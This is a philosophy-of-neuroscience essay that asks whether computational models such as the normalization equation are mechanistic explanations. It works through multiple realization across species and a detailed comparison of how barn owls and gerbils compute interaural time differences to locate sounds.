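Carandini and Heeger called normalization a *canonical neural computation*, an operation that recurs in many brain areas and species. Researchers have fitted versions of the normalization equation to neurons in the retina, the auditory cortex and the fruit fly's olfactory system, and to monkey neurons that respond to the value of a possible reward. In *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023) found it in mice too, with a range of strengths similar to those in cats and macaques. This is good evidence that the computation is widespread, but it doesn't show that mice, cats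 and macaques carry it out in the same way.

### One computation, several mechanisms

In 1994 Carandini and Heeger suggested that neurons in the visual cortex could perform division through a mechanism called *shunting inhibition*. Inhibitory signals open ordinary ion channels in a neuron's membrane, which makes it easier for current to leak out. By Ohm's law, the change in voltage equals the input current divided by the membrane's conductance, so doubling the conductance halves the effect of the same input.

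If the proposal were right, blocking the receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory neurotransmitter, would eliminate normalization. When experimenters blocked them in the visual cortex, one pattern still suppressed the response to another. Chirimuuta recounts that Carandini and Heeger had already suggested an alternative, a change in how readily the neuron responds to excitation, and that later work found some evidence for it.

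A similar experiment on fruit flies gave a different result. The fly's receptor neurons detect odours and send signals to the antennal lobe. If a neuron in the lobe responds to one odour, adding a second odour that does not drive it reduces its response, and the normalization equation predicts the size of the reduction well. A drug that blocks GABA greatly weakens this effect. The fly seems to normalize by inhibiting the endings of the incoming nerve fibres, so they pass on less of their signal.

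In the retina, much of the adjustment to background light happens inside single photoreceptors, without any network of neurons. Researchers still disagree about how the visual cortex performs normalization. Heavily used synapses may temporarily transmit less, or the cortex may amplify weak inputs more than strong ones. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* builds on evidence for the second possibility. Although the paper proposes a particular circuit, it describes normalization as a computation that various mechanisms could implement.

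The details also vary within one brain area. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* (2020) reports that normalization differs between layers of the macaque's primary visual cortex in its timing, its spatial scale and the patterns that trigger it. These results count against researchers' common assumption that one process serves all the neurons in an area.

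The case for multiple realization here is strong, mainly because of the contrast between the fly and the visual cortex. Researchers found that the mechanisms differ by interfering with each one separately, which they could not have learned just by fitting the equation to both.

### Variation within one species

Mechanisms may also differ between animals of the same species. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied this possibility in 2004 by simulating a small circuit from the nervous system that controls the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three types of neuron fire in a fixed order. The researchers varied the number of each type of ion channel in the neurons and the strengths of the seven connections between them, which gave 20,250,000 simulated circuits.

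About 450,000 of these circuits, or roughly 2 per cent, produced a rhythm that met all the criteria the researchers had drawn from recordings of real lobsters. The successful circuits did not cluster around one set of values. Some had nearly identical rhythms even though their channels and connections differed greatly in strength.

Simulations show that two lobsters with the same rhythm need not have the same underlying values, though they cannot show how much real lobsters differ. A model that specifies every value might therefore fit only one animal. But all the simulated circuits had the same three types of neuron and the same pattern of connections. Whether they count as one mechanism or 450,000 depends on how finely we specify the phenomenon. One model could explain the firing order in all of them, but it would have to leave the exact strengths unspecified, so it could not predict what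 a given drug would do to a particular lobster.

A mechanism may change within one individual. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on multiple realizability describes a more radical form of it, in which one system realizes the same mental state in different ways at different times. A model of that system might then be accurate only for a particular period. Anyone who accepts narrow explanations has to accept that some of them will be very narrow.

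### The argument against the mechanists

Chirimuuta argues that explanations using canonical neural computations are not mechanistic. We can set out the reasoning as follows:

1. The normalization equation describes circuits in many brain areas and species.
2. The mechanisms in these circuits differ significantly, even when researchers describe them very abstractly.
3. What the circuits share is therefore a computation and not a mechanism.
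4. If every explanatory model in computational neuroscience were mechanistic, each would have to satisfy the 3M requirement, and adding accurate detail would usually make it explain better.
5. Adding mechanistic detail to the normalization equation does not make it explain better. It ties the equation to particular circuits and hides what they have in common.
6. The equation nevertheless contributes to real explanations of why neurons behave as they do.
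7. Therefore some explanatory models in computational neuroscience are not mechanistic.

Chirimuuta calls the claim that detail improves an explanation the "more details the better" assumption. She finds it in Kaplan's 2011 claim that a more accurate and detailed model of a target explains that target better, other things being equal. Craver and Kaplan later disputed this reading of their view. But even taken literally, Kaplan's claim concerns a single target. It implies that more detail about the fly would improve an explanation of the fly, but not that it would improve an explanation of what flies and cats have in common, which is the kind of case the fifth premise describes.

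The claim that the mechanisms differ even under a very abstract description is also open to doubt. In the fly, and probably in the visual cortex, something reduces each neuron's response in proportion to the activity of a group. Like the sensor-and-switch description of the thermostats, this description is abstract but still mentions parts. It fits single photoreceptors less well, because their adjustment happens inside one cell. A mechanist could answer that photoreceptors follow the same equation without belonging to the same kind of mechanism, but would then have to give up on a single mechanistic model for all the cases.

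The conclusion does not count against narrow explanations. Chirimuuta thinks that mechanistic and computational models both have a place, and that mechanistic ones are more useful to someone developing a drug. She makes a stronger remark in the paper's abstract, that because canonical computations have so many realizations, examining the underlying mechanisms "carries little explanatory weight". This would come close to the necessity claim if it meant that a model of the fly's circuit does little to explain how the fly normalizes odours. It is much more plausible as a remark about what the many circuits share.

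### Minimal models and efficient coding

A mechanist could accept that detail does not always help and still call the normalization equation a mechanistic model with most of the detail left out. Chirimuuta answers by distinguishing two kinds of *minimal model* that philosophers had already described and adding a third.

*A-minimal models* include only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon. Her example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends along its fibre. The model shows how the pulse arises as the membrane lets through more or less sodium and potassium, but it does not describe the channels they pass through, which researchers discovered later. It fits many types of neuron in different species because it omits the channels. Such a model is still mechanistic because its terms roughly correspond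 to real causes.

*B-minimal models* come from Robert Batterman's work on physics. Near the critical point, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears, fluids made of quite different molecules behave in the same way, and physicists describe them with the same number, called a critical exponent. Physicists can show mathematically why the molecular details make almost no difference. Batterman holds that this derivation explains the shared behaviour without describing the causes at work in any particular fluid.

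Chirimuuta calls her own kind of model *I-minimal*, with the "I" standing for both "interpretative" and "informational". These models ignore the biology of the cells and describe how neurons process information. They help explain why neurons should behave as the model describes. As in Batterman's cases, the normalization equation fits many different systems. But no one has derived mathematically that the details of those systems are irrelevant, so the explanation has to come from what the computation is useful for.

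This is an *efficient coding explanation*. Neighbouring points in a natural image tend to be alike, so neurons that respond to them often carry the same information. Image compression saves space by exploiting this kind of repetition. In the early 1960s Horace Barlow suggested that the visual system also reduces repetition, and in 2001 Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed by simulation that normalization makes the responses of visual and auditory neurons more independent. On this account, the neurons normalize because doing so lets them carry more information.

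The clearest example in Chirimuuta's paper is the *Gabor function*, a wave that fades out on all sides. Researchers often use it to describe the region of the visual field that drives a neuron in the primary visual cortex. Nothing in the function corresponds to a part of a neuron, so it fails the 3M requirement completely. In 1985, however, John Daugman pointed out that this shape gives the best possible compromise between information about where a pattern is and how fine its stripes are. If the visual cortex had no use for information about stripes, we would expect it to have a different kind of neuron. The explanation therefore answers a question about what would happen if things were different, which many mechanists treat as a mark of real explanation.

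Daugman's explanation covers one brain area and one type of cell, a scope no wider than that of many mechanistic models. An explanation can therefore be non-mechanistic without being wide. This weakens any attempt to use efficient coding to support the demand for wide scope.

Efficient coding also seems to explain something other than how the cells work. Chirimuuta compares it with what the biologist Ernst Mayr called ultimate causes, which lie in an organism's evolutionary past. She extends the idea to causes in the organism's development and recent experience. Such an explanation is closer to an etiological one than to a constitutive one. It can be correct without making a constitutive explanation of the same neuron any better or worse.

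Another difficulty with using efficient coding to explain why normalization is so widespread is that normalization may serve other functions. Chirimuuta lists several that researchers have proposed: reducing repetition, keeping a neuron selective when the contrast of an image increases, helping an animal tell similar stimuli apart, and selecting the strongest of several signals. She accepts that the broad role of normalization probably differs between systems. If so, the question of why many systems normalize may have several answers, each of fairly narrow scope.

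### Mathematical functions and convergent evolution

Frances Egan reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the idea that a computation is useful. On her view, a *function-theoretic explanation* identifies the mathematical function a system computes and shows how computing it amounts to exercising some capacity. A standard example is David Marr's theory of vision, in which the visual system finds edges by computing a function that picks out sharp changes in brightness. In ordinary surroundings, those changes tend to occur at the edges of objects. According to Dewhurst, Egan thinks such an account can explain even if nothing in it corresponds to the parts of a neural mechanism.

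Knowing which function a system computes explains some things, such as why the system mistakes a sharp shadow for an edge. But the same account would be true of a lookup table that stored the function's output for every possible image. The table and the brain would find edges in very different ways, and damage would affect them differently. A function-theoretic explanation has wide scope because it doesn't distinguish between them, and for the same reason it doesn't explain how either works.

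Michael Strevens considers a similar argument from *convergent evolution*, the independent origin of similar biological forms and functions (Powell and Mariscal, 2015, *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*). Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately. If lineages with different genes and patterns of growth arrive at the same result, the underlying details seem to make no difference to it. A model that treated those details as a *black box*, stating what they do but not how, could then completely explain why such eyes evolve.

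Hardcastle (2018), in a review of *Explanation and Integration in Mind and Brain Science*, presents Strevens as favouring explanations that focus on what the different solutions have in common. Strevens's own conclusion in *The Whole Story* (2017) is more cautious. He weighs the arguments on both sides and tentatively rejects the view that a black-box model is complete. One reason to sympathise with this conclusion is that convergence itself needs explaining. Many different developmental processes can produce an eye, but presumably not every process can, and a model that leaves them in a black box doesn't show what the successful ones have in common.

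Hardcastle also notes that we can ask why a fly's eye has the structure it has or why eyes in general work as they do. Both questions are reasonable, and answering them requires different facts.

### Kaplan's reply

In *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*, Kaplan (2017) accepts that different circuits can carry out the same computation, but denies that this shows that computational explanation is distinct from mechanistic explanation. He says the argument for a distinction depends on confusions about the "proper scope" of mechanistic explanation and about what multiple realization implies.

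We can use Dewhurst's summary to set out the reply in four steps. First, an abstract description of a phenomenon, for instance as the computation of a certain function, can be true of many systems. Second, each of those systems still has a particular mechanism that carries out the computation. Third, the 3M requirement concerns only a model's own target, so different models of the same computation can all satisfy it, each for its own system. Fourth, a model that explains how one system computes a function has therefore not failed just because it doesn't fit another system that computes the same function.

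On this reply, a model of inhibition in the fly's antennal lobe can explain how the fly normalizes odours even though it doesn't fit the visual cortex, which it was never meant to describe. Multiple realization shows that no single detailed model will cover both systems. This would count against mechanistic explanation only if a mechanistic explanation of a computation had to cover every system that performs it, and the 3M requirement doesn't include that condition.

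The GABA experiments support this. The drug's failure to abolish suppression in the visual cortex counted against shunting inhibition there, but it gave no reason to doubt the explanation of normalization in the fly. If a mechanistic model had to cover every circuit that normalizes, the cortical result would have refuted the fly model too.

The argument against the mechanists also depends on narrow explanations. Researchers know that normalization has several mechanisms only because they have studied particular circuits and found that these work differently. Someone who denied that a model of the fly's circuit explains anything would still need that model, or something close to it, to show that the fly's circuit normalizes differently from the cat's.

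Kaplan's reply is less successful if it is meant to show that all computational explanation is mechanistic. Hardcastle reads the chapter as making the more modest point that higher-level explanations are valuable, but that for some questions it is also useful to know how a particular system carries out a computation. Few people would disagree, and Chirimuuta certainly would not. But Kaplan also says that the "mechanistic character" of computational explanations becomes clear once the confusions are gone, and the point about scope does not establish this much stronger claim.

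### How one system does it and why many do

Suppose several systems compute a function f. The *how question*, "How does this system compute f?", is a request for a constitutive explanation of one system. The *why question*, "Why do many systems compute f?", is a resemblance question in Weber and Lefevere's sense.

A good answer to the how question identifies the parts of one circuit and shows what would happen if someone changed them. For the fly, the answer includes the inhibitory connections and the effect of the drug. Adding that cats also normalize does not further explain how the fly does it. The necessity claim is therefore false for how questions, unless its defender can say why inhibitory connections explain the fly's responses only if other animals have similar connections.

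The improvement claim is harder to dismiss, because facts about other systems can help researchers find an explanation. Knowing that inhibition produces normalization in flies is a reason to test for it in cats, though in this case the test was disappointing. The equation also helps, because it specifies precisely what a mechanism in the cat must do. But it is hard to see how either the fly finding or the equation improves the finished explanation of normalization in cats, which fits the separate-good claim.

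The why question is different because, like other resemblance questions, it can't be answered by listing the separate mechanisms. An answer has to refer to something the systems share, such as a need to handle signals that vary enormously in strength, and to some process that favours circuits that meet that need. Chirimuuta is right that more detail about the individual circuits would not help much here.

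A mechanist might reply that natural selection and learning are mechanisms too, so the answer to the why question is mechanistic. That may be so, but the mechanism would be different from the one inside the circuit, and efficient coding explanations do not specify it. They rely on the assumption that some process tends to improve the coding of information, without establishing whether that process is evolution, development or short-term adaptation. This is a gap, because showing that a computation would be useful does not show that the circuit has it for that reason.

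Hardcastle complains that philosophers worked out roughly thirty years ago that different questions need different explanations. The distinction is old, but it is easy to lose in this debate because "explain normalization" can refer to either question. Someone asking why will find a model of one circuit much too narrow, while someone asking how will find the equation uninformative.

### Types of system and sets of models

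Ross offers a case in which the question about many systems has a more rigorous answer than efficient coding can give. Neurons with class I excitability can fire at very low rates when their input is just strong enough, and fire steadily faster as it increases. These neurons can differ greatly in their ion channels. Mathematicians have shown that detailed models of them all reduce to the same simple equation near the point where firing begins. Ross argues that this explains why the neurons behave alike, and that the mechanist framework cannot accommodate the explanation. The explanation works like Batterman's examples from physics, by showing that the differences don't matter.

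If this is right, neuroscience sometimes has the mathematical derivations that Chirimuuta thought it lacked. The case also supports wide explanations better than normalization does, because the derivation shows why different details lead to the same behaviour instead of pointing to an advantage they all provide.

However, it explains a *type* of neuron. We could understand one neuron's channels well enough to predict the effect of blocking any of them and still not know why neurons with other channels fire in the same way. Nor can we learn from the simple equation which channel to block in order to silence a particular neuron. Ross's example gives mechanists a reason to admit that some explanations in neuroscience don't describe a single mechanism, but no reason to withdraw an explanation of a particular cell. The derivation also applies only to neurons whose behaviour meets certain mathematical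 conditions, and researchers have to study particular neurons to find out which ones do.

Hochstein questions both sides' assumption that a single model must provide the whole explanation. He holds that scientists spread a mechanistic explanation over several models, each giving some of the information about the mechanism. For the fly, one model might give the normalization equation, another the wiring of the antennal lobe and a third the chemistry of the synapses. The equation alone would not explain how the fly normalizes odours, but it could still be part of the explanation.

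This fits the way neuroscientists work and makes it less pressing to decide whether the equation is mechanistic. It also complicates scope, because one explanation may include an equation that fits hundreds of circuits and a wiring diagram that fits only one. The set of models explains the fly only if they are compatible and all true of the fly, so the explanation's scope is no wider than that of its narrowest essential model, even if the equation also fits other animals.

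Hochstein's view makes the 3M requirement harder to apply. If no single model has to explain by itself, a critic can't reject the equation just because some of its terms correspond to nothing in the circuit. But someone still has to decide which models belong in the set. Otherwise a mechanist could make any equation that fits the data part of an explanation by pairing it with a description of the relevant cells.

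Kaplan's main example is how birds and mammals locate sounds, and researchers understand both mechanisms relatively well. Normalization is a weaker test of Kaplan's reply, because nobody has settled how the visual cortex does it. A critic could say that narrow explanations look adequate there only because they are unfinished.

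## How birds and mammals locate sounds: two narrow explanations of one capacity

Birds and mammals can locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. As Dewhurst recounts, Kaplan argues that they do this with similar computations but quite different mechanisms. Researchers understand the barn owl's mechanism much better than any mammal's.

### The interaural time difference

A sound from straight ahead reaches both ears together, and a sound from the right reaches the right ear first. The gap between the two arrivals is the *interaural time difference*, or ITD. For a distant source, a simple approximation is

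ITD = d × sin θ / c

where d is the distance between the ears, θ is the angle of the source from straight ahead and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. If a person's ears are 20 centimetres apart and the source is 30 degrees to the right, the ITD is 0.2 × 0.5 / 343 seconds, or about 290 microseconds (millionths of a second). At 90 degrees it is about 580 microseconds.

Real values are somewhat larger because the sound has to travel round the head. Sierksma and Borst (2024), in *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons mitigates their predisposition*, report a largest ITD of about 750 microseconds for humans and 130 for the Mongolian gerbil, a small rodent that many hearing researchers study.

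Rumana's *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience* quotes an equation for the barn owl that the neuroscientists Andrew Moiseff and Masakazu Konishi gave in 1981. A sound's direction in degrees is 0.38 × ITD − 0.54, where ITD is the interaural time difference in microseconds. A source 30 degrees to the right therefore produces an ITD of about 80 microseconds. In complete darkness, an owl can turn its head to within one or two degrees of a loudspeaker. By the equation, a change of one or two degrees alters the ITD by only about 3 to 5 microseconds, while a single nerve impulse lasts around 1,000 microseconds. How can a brain measure intervals so much shorter than its own signals?

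### The Jeffress model

The psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed an answer in 1948, long before anyone could test it on single cells. His model works in four steps:

1. Neurons from each ear fire at a fixed point in each cycle of the sound wave, so the timing of their impulses, or spikes, preserves the timing of the sound.
2. Their fibres act as *delay lines*. The further a spike has to travel along a fibre, the later it arrives.
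3. The fibres from the two ears run in opposite directions along a row of neurons and connect to each one. These neurons are *coincidence detectors*, which fire most when spikes from both ears arrive at the same moment.
4. A spike from the ear that heard the sound first has a head start, so it gets further along the row before it meets the spike from the other ear. The position of the most active neuron therefore indicates the direction of the sound.

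Each neuron has an *internal delay*, which is the difference between the times signals take to reach it from the two ears. It fires most when this delay cancels the ITD. The position of the most active neuron in the row therefore represents the ITD, an arrangement researchers call a place code or a map.

### The barn owl

Catherine Carr and Konishi found a very similar arrangement in the barn owl, in work published in 1988 and 1990. Dewey (2024) describes the anatomy in *Anatomy's role in mechanistic explanations of organism behaviour*. Cells in a timing nucleus on each side of the brain, the nucleus magnocellularis, send fibres to another nucleus, the nucleus laminaris. Fibres carrying signals from one ear enter the nucleus laminaris at its upper surface, and those carrying signals from the other ear enter at its lower surface. The fibres run straight through and connect to cells along the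 way.

A spike takes roughly 200 microseconds to cross the nucleus. If the right ear leads by 80 microseconds, the two spikes should meet 70 per cent of the way along the right ear's fibre. By then the right ear's spike has been travelling through the nucleus for 140 microseconds and the left ear's for 60, a difference equal to the right ear's 80-microsecond lead.

Terry Takahashi and colleagues had tested the timing pathway in 1984 by injecting lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to silence cells in the timing nucleus. Neurons in the midbrain that normally respond to sounds from particular directions were no longer sensitive to the ITD (Carr and Soares, 2002, *Evolutionary Convergence and Shared Computational Principles in the Auditory System*). The experiment shows that the owl's midbrain depends on this pathway for information about ITDs. The result would have been the same if the next nucleus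 compared the spikes by some method other than delay lines, so the case for a map depends mainly on Carr and Konishi's work.

The model also has to deal with an ambiguity in Jeffress's scheme at high frequencies. An 8-kilohertz tone repeats every 125 microseconds. When the right ear leads by 80 microseconds, spikes from one cycle at the right ear also coincide with spikes from a neighbouring cycle at the left ear, at the position for an ITD of 80 − 125, or −45 microseconds. A second group of cells then fires as though there were a source about 18 degrees to the left.

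The owl can tell the real source from the false one because most natural sounds contain many frequencies. At 6 kilohertz a cycle lasts 167 microseconds, which moves the false source to about 34 degrees left, while the real one stays at 30 degrees right. Dewey explains that cells in the midbrain add up the activity for each direction across frequencies and suppress the weaker peaks, so only the direction common to all the frequencies remains. A model that left out this step would predict that owls often turn the wrong way.

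### The mammalian circuit

Mammals compare signals from the two ears in the *medial superior olive*, a group of cells in the brainstem. These cells are coincidence detectors too. Each cell receives excitation from the left ear on one side and from the right ear on the other, and usually fires only if several of these signals arrive almost together.

In 2002 Carr and Soares described the mammalian circuit as resembling the Jeffress model and said the best evidence for a map came from the cat. Later evidence has not supported this. Sierksma and Borst point out that the delays anatomists estimated from the paths of cats' nerve fibres did not match the delays of the cells, and they think there is no persuasive evidence for a map in any mammal.

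A cell's *best ITD* is the one at which it fires most. In 2001 David McAlpine and colleagues reported from recordings in guinea pigs that cells responding to lower frequencies tended to have larger best ITDs. According to *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* (2022), several studies of mammals have found that best ITDs on each side of the brain centre on about one eighth of a cycle. At 500 hertz that is 250 microseconds, nearly twice the largest ITD a gerbil hears. These findings are surprising if each cell stands for one direction, because best ITDs should then be spread across the range that the animal's head can produce.

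Such a cell can still carry information about direction. Suppose it fires at a rate of

R = 50 × [1 + cos(2πf × (ITD − b))]

where f is the frequency of the sound and b is the cell's best ITD, so that the rate varies between 0 and 100. With f at 500 hertz and b at 250 microseconds, the rate is about 68 when a sound comes from the gerbil's far left, 85 when it comes from straight ahead and 97 when it comes from the far right. It never reaches 100, but it rises steadily as the source moves to the right. A cell with its best ITD at zero would be much less useful, since its rate would fall only from 100 to 96 between the front and either side and would be the same for left and right.

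Researchers call this *slope coding*, as opposed to the *peak coding* of the Jeffress model. Cells on each side of the brain mostly respond most strongly to sounds from the opposite side. The animal could therefore work out a sound's direction by comparing total activity on the two sides of the brain, without a map.

### Does inhibition set the delay?

If mammals have no orderly delay lines, something else must produce the internal delays. Antje Brand, Benedikt Grothe, McAlpine and colleagues proposed in 2002 that precisely timed inhibition produces these delays in the gerbil. Inhibition driven by the far ear would arrive just before that ear's excitation and suppress its early part. The excitation would then peak later, so the sound would have to reach the far ear earlier for excitation from the two ears to coincide.

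The main evidence came from experiments with strychnine, which blocks the receptors for this inhibition. Applying it to the medial superior olive moved cells' best ITDs towards zero, as the proposal predicts. *Predicting the Influence of Axon Myelination on Sound Localization Precision* (2022) cites further support from experiments that simulated the inhibition electrically in living cells. In these experiments, the timing of the inhibition could shift a cell's best ITD.

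Sierksma and Borst think that strychnine probably produced its effect by acting on a different type of ion channel. If they are right, the drug experiment does not show what the inhibition does. The electrical experiments avoid this problem, but they show only that inhibition *can* shift the best ITD, not how much it does so in a hearing animal.

Their own recordings suggest another source for the delays. They played mixtures of tones to anaesthetized gerbils and varied the ITD between −2 and +2 milliseconds. Of 106 cells in young animals, 95 were sensitive to the ITD. Around 20 days after birth, the average best ITD was about 280 microseconds, far outside the natural range. In adults the average was about 40 microseconds, and 65 per cent of cells had a best ITD inside the natural range.

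They also measured each cell's response time to a click in one ear alone. In 71 cells, the difference between the two ears' response times correlated well with the best ITD (r = 0.71). This suggests that much of the internal delay arises before the signals reach the cell, in longer travel times from the far ear. The results call for caution, partly because the experimenters changed the ITD in steps of 100 microseconds, which is coarse for an animal whose natural range extends only 130 microseconds to either side, so they had to estimate each cell's peak by fitting a curve.

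Sierksma and Borst suggest that hearing corrects the young animals' bias. In their computer model, connections grow stronger if they are active just before the cell fires and weaker if they are active just after. Training on natural ITDs moved the model cells' best ITDs into the natural range, but more slowly for cells tuned to low frequencies. This would explain why most of the adult cells that remain outside the range are tuned to low frequencies. Sierksma and Borst acknowledge that nobody has yet observed this kind of learning in these cells.

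In a recent review, *Cellular Strategies for Frequency-Dependent Computation of Interaural Time Difference*, Yamada and Kuba (2022) write that the role of inhibition remains under debate. In another, *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*, Keine and Englitz (2025) say researchers generally agree that the mammalian cells detect coincidences, but describe both the origin of the internal delays and the role of inhibition as "still actively debated".

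The contrast between birds and mammals is therefore less sharp than it looked twenty years ago. Most adult gerbil cells in Sierksma and Borst's sample have peaks inside the natural range, as the Jeffress model requires, and some cells in the owl's midbrain that respond to very low frequencies have peaks outside it. The two groups still differ in that researchers have found an orderly set of delay lines in owls and chickens but not in any mammal. Inhibition is also more diffuse in birds, where it mainly adjusts how strongly the cells respond, whereas in mammals it is precisely timed to the sound, though its function there is unsettled.

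### Questions that one model answers and the other gets wrong

The two models predict different results for the same intervention or observation. The table compares the owl's map with slope coding by a gerbil's low-frequency cells. The answers in the last row follow from the models, not from experiments.

| Question | Owl: map of place | Gerbil: slope coding |
|---|---|---|
| Which cells fire most for a sound 30 degrees to the right? | Those at one position in the nucleus laminaris | Low-frequency cells throughout the left medial superior olive |
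| How does a cell's firing change as the source moves from the front to the far right? | It peaks at the cell's own direction and then falls | It keeps rising |
| What happens if a small cluster of neighbouring cells dies? | The animal becomes worse at locating sounds from one direction | The animal becomes slightly worse at locating sounds from every direction |

Someone who applied the owl model to gerbils, or the gerbil model to owls, would be wrong about where the cells are, how they differ from one another and what produces their delays. Both animals nevertheless fit the description "compares the arrival times of spikes from the two ears and computes the ITD", which doesn't mention any of these.

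Experimenters have tested one such difference in people. In a map, the same cell could remain the most active when a sound gets quieter, even if every cell fires less. If the brain compares total activity on the two sides, a quieter sound could reduce the difference between them. In the gerbil example above, a sound from the far right gives rates of about 97 on one side and 68 on the other. Halving both rates would give the same difference as a louder sound with half the ITD, so the source should seem closer to the middle unless the brain corrects for loudness.

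*Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity* (2019) derived predictions for human listeners from recordings of barn owl and macaque cells. The model based on macaque cells correctly predicted that the direction people hear a sound coming from depends on its loudness. This result does not show that the owl model fails to explain how owls locate sounds.

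Models based on the Jeffress scheme had predicted a lot of human listening data, even though nobody had found the delay lines in a mammal. Such success is weak evidence about the human mechanism, because a model without delay lines can often fit the same data. For example, *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* uses two broad channels to account for people's ability to pick out a sound from noise when the signals at the two ears differ.

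This supports Kaplan's point about scope. According to Dewhurst, Kaplan also holds that models of both mechanisms can meet the 3M requirement. This is fair for the owl. A model of the mammalian circuit that includes coincidence detection probably meets the requirement to that extent, but if it also attributes the internal delay to timed inhibition, that part may not correspond to anything real. The fault would then be a false claim about gerbils, and only more evidence from gerbils or similar animals, rather than from owls, could correct it.

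"Mammals" may also be too wide a taxon. A best ITD of 250 microseconds lies outside a gerbil's natural range but well inside a human's. A human cell with the same tuning as the gerbil cell in the example would fire most for a sound slightly to one side, and less as the source moved further round. The gerbil model therefore can't be applied to humans without allowing for head size.

### Explaining why the mechanism fits the task

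Rumana argues that these models leave something out, because even a complete description of the owl's circuit doesn't explain why a circuit with those features is suited to locating sounds. A *task-fitting explanation* explains this by identifying the constraints a system has to satisfy to succeed at the task and showing which of its features satisfy them. *Generic constraints* apply to every system that performs the task, whereas *specific constraints* apply only to some of them.

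Rumana finds generic constraints by designing the simplest device that could locate a sound. It has two microphones with an insulating block between them. The first microphone to pick up the sound starts a motor that turns the block towards that side, and the second stops it. If the speed is right, the device ends up facing the source. With the owl's ITDs, it would have to turn through 30 degrees in 80 microseconds, which is about a thousand revolutions per second. No animal could turn that fast, but the device is meant to show what the task requires of anything that performs it, leaving aside the limits of muscle and bone.

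Rumana suggests that the owl also faces two specific constraints. It has to concentrate information about direction in a small cluster of neurons on one side of the brain, so that the information doesn't interfere with other demands on the system that prepares movements. The information can also move through only a few levels of anatomy at a time, from the whole animal down to the cluster and back up again. These constraints would explain why the owl's mechanism has ten working parts, six to concentrate the information and four to turn it into a movement of the whole head. Rumana calls the account speculative. In the 2024 paper, published under the name Dewey, Rumana presented this explanation as mechanistic, but now thinks it is a different kind that complements mechanistic explanation.

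Rumana discusses only the owl, but the idea extends to mammals. Any animal that uses ITDs has to preserve the timing of a sound until it can compare the two ears. Carr and Soares describe features that help both birds and mammals do this, such as very large synapses that pass on spikes reliably, receptors that open and close quickly, and potassium channels that cut each response short. If responses lasted longer, signals that arrived well apart would add together, and the cell could not distinguish them from signals that arrived together. Carr and Soares think that birds and mammals probably evolved these circuits independently, partly because eardrums appear to have evolved at least five times among land vertebrates. If so, the shared task would explain why the circuits are similar.

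This explains well why the two systems are alike, and it has wide scope, but it doesn't explain how either system works. The device with two microphones has neither delay lines nor a map, so the task alone doesn't require them. We also can't infer from the task whether inhibition sets the gerbil's internal delay, since the gerbil would succeed either way. Rumana accepts that a task-fitting explanation accounts for why success is *possible*, and a mechanistic explanation for how the animal actually succeeds. Task-fitting explanations aren't always wide either, since the ten working parts depend on constraints that Rumana attributes specifically to the owl.

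A shared principle might explain why the mechanisms differ. Sierksma and Borst cite an argument that the best way to encode ITDs depends on frequency. At low frequencies, natural ITDs are a small fraction of a cycle, so a cell's firing changes very little near its peak and the slope carries more information. At higher frequencies, peaks spread across the natural range work better. This would account for slope coding in a gerbil's low-frequency cells and peak coding in most of an owl's. However, Sierksma and Borst's model produces the same pattern from uneven travel times and a simple learning rule, without selecting for the best code, so gerbils could have slope coding for reasons unrelated to how well it encodes ITDs.

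### One mechanism or several?

Kaplan's example assumes that birds and mammals have different mechanisms, but whether they do depends on how finely we classify mechanisms. In *Bird Brains*, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro dispute a similar assumption about hearing. Mammals process sound in the layered neocortex, while birds use clusters of cells in a different-looking part of the forebrain. Polger and Shapiro argue that this difference is superficial and that birds and mammals hear by the same kind of mechanism, because similar types of neuron process sound in both and connect to one another in nearly identical ways.

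Their example concerns the forebrain, so it doesn't settle how to classify the timing circuits in the brainstem. But they also give a general test. For two systems to count as multiple realizers of one kind, it must be true that:

- one way of classifying them puts them in the same kind;
- another way puts them in different kinds;
- the features that separate them in the second classification are among those that make them members of the shared kind in the first;
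- the difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of that kind.

The owl and the gerbil clearly meet the first two conditions, since both detect ITDs and only the owl has known delay lines. The third condition excludes differences irrelevant to the task. For example, bird cells contain a potassium channel that the equivalent mammalian cells lack, but Carr and Soares say nobody knows whether this difference matters, because the mammalian cells have a closely related channel. The source of the internal delay does meet this condition, because a coincidence detector needs some internal delay to prefer one side over the other.

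The fourth condition is harder to meet. Some gerbil cells have peaks inside the natural range and others outside it, so the position of the peak varies within one animal and can't by itself show that gerbils and owls have different mechanisms. The presence or absence of an orderly map is a better candidate. But birds also differ from one another. In chickens only the fibres from the opposite ear form delay lines, whereas in owls the fibres from both ears do.

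Owls, chickens and gerbils all share one mechanism if we describe it as "coincidence detectors with a range of internal delays". If we specify what produces the delays, birds differ from mammals, and if we specify which fibres produce them, owls differ from chickens. A critic of Kaplan could choose the coarsest description and deny that this is a case of multiple realization. Kaplan would lose his example, but the critic would have provided a mechanistic model of wide scope, which does not support the view that shared computations cannot be explained mechanistically. An experimenter who wanted to know which cells to silence to impair an owl's hearing on one side would still need the finer description.

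A finer classification does not always follow the boundary between birds and mammals either. Yamada and Kuba compare individual cells and find that gerbil cells, like chicken cells tuned to low frequencies, have long dendrites, the branches that receive signals. But the gerbil's synapses are spread evenly along the dendrites, which in the chicken is typical of cells tuned to high frequencies.

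## What a narrow explanation must still get right

A model of the gerbil's timing circuit doesn't have to fit the owl, but it can still be wrong about the gerbil. It may attribute a delay to inhibition when longer travel times cause it, or include cells that play no part. Philosophers have proposed several standards for judging a model of one system. Most of these standards draw on James Woodward's *interventionist* account of causation, which treats a cause as something people could in principle alter to change its effect. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, count Craver, Kaplan and Glennan among the mechanists who have adopted this account.

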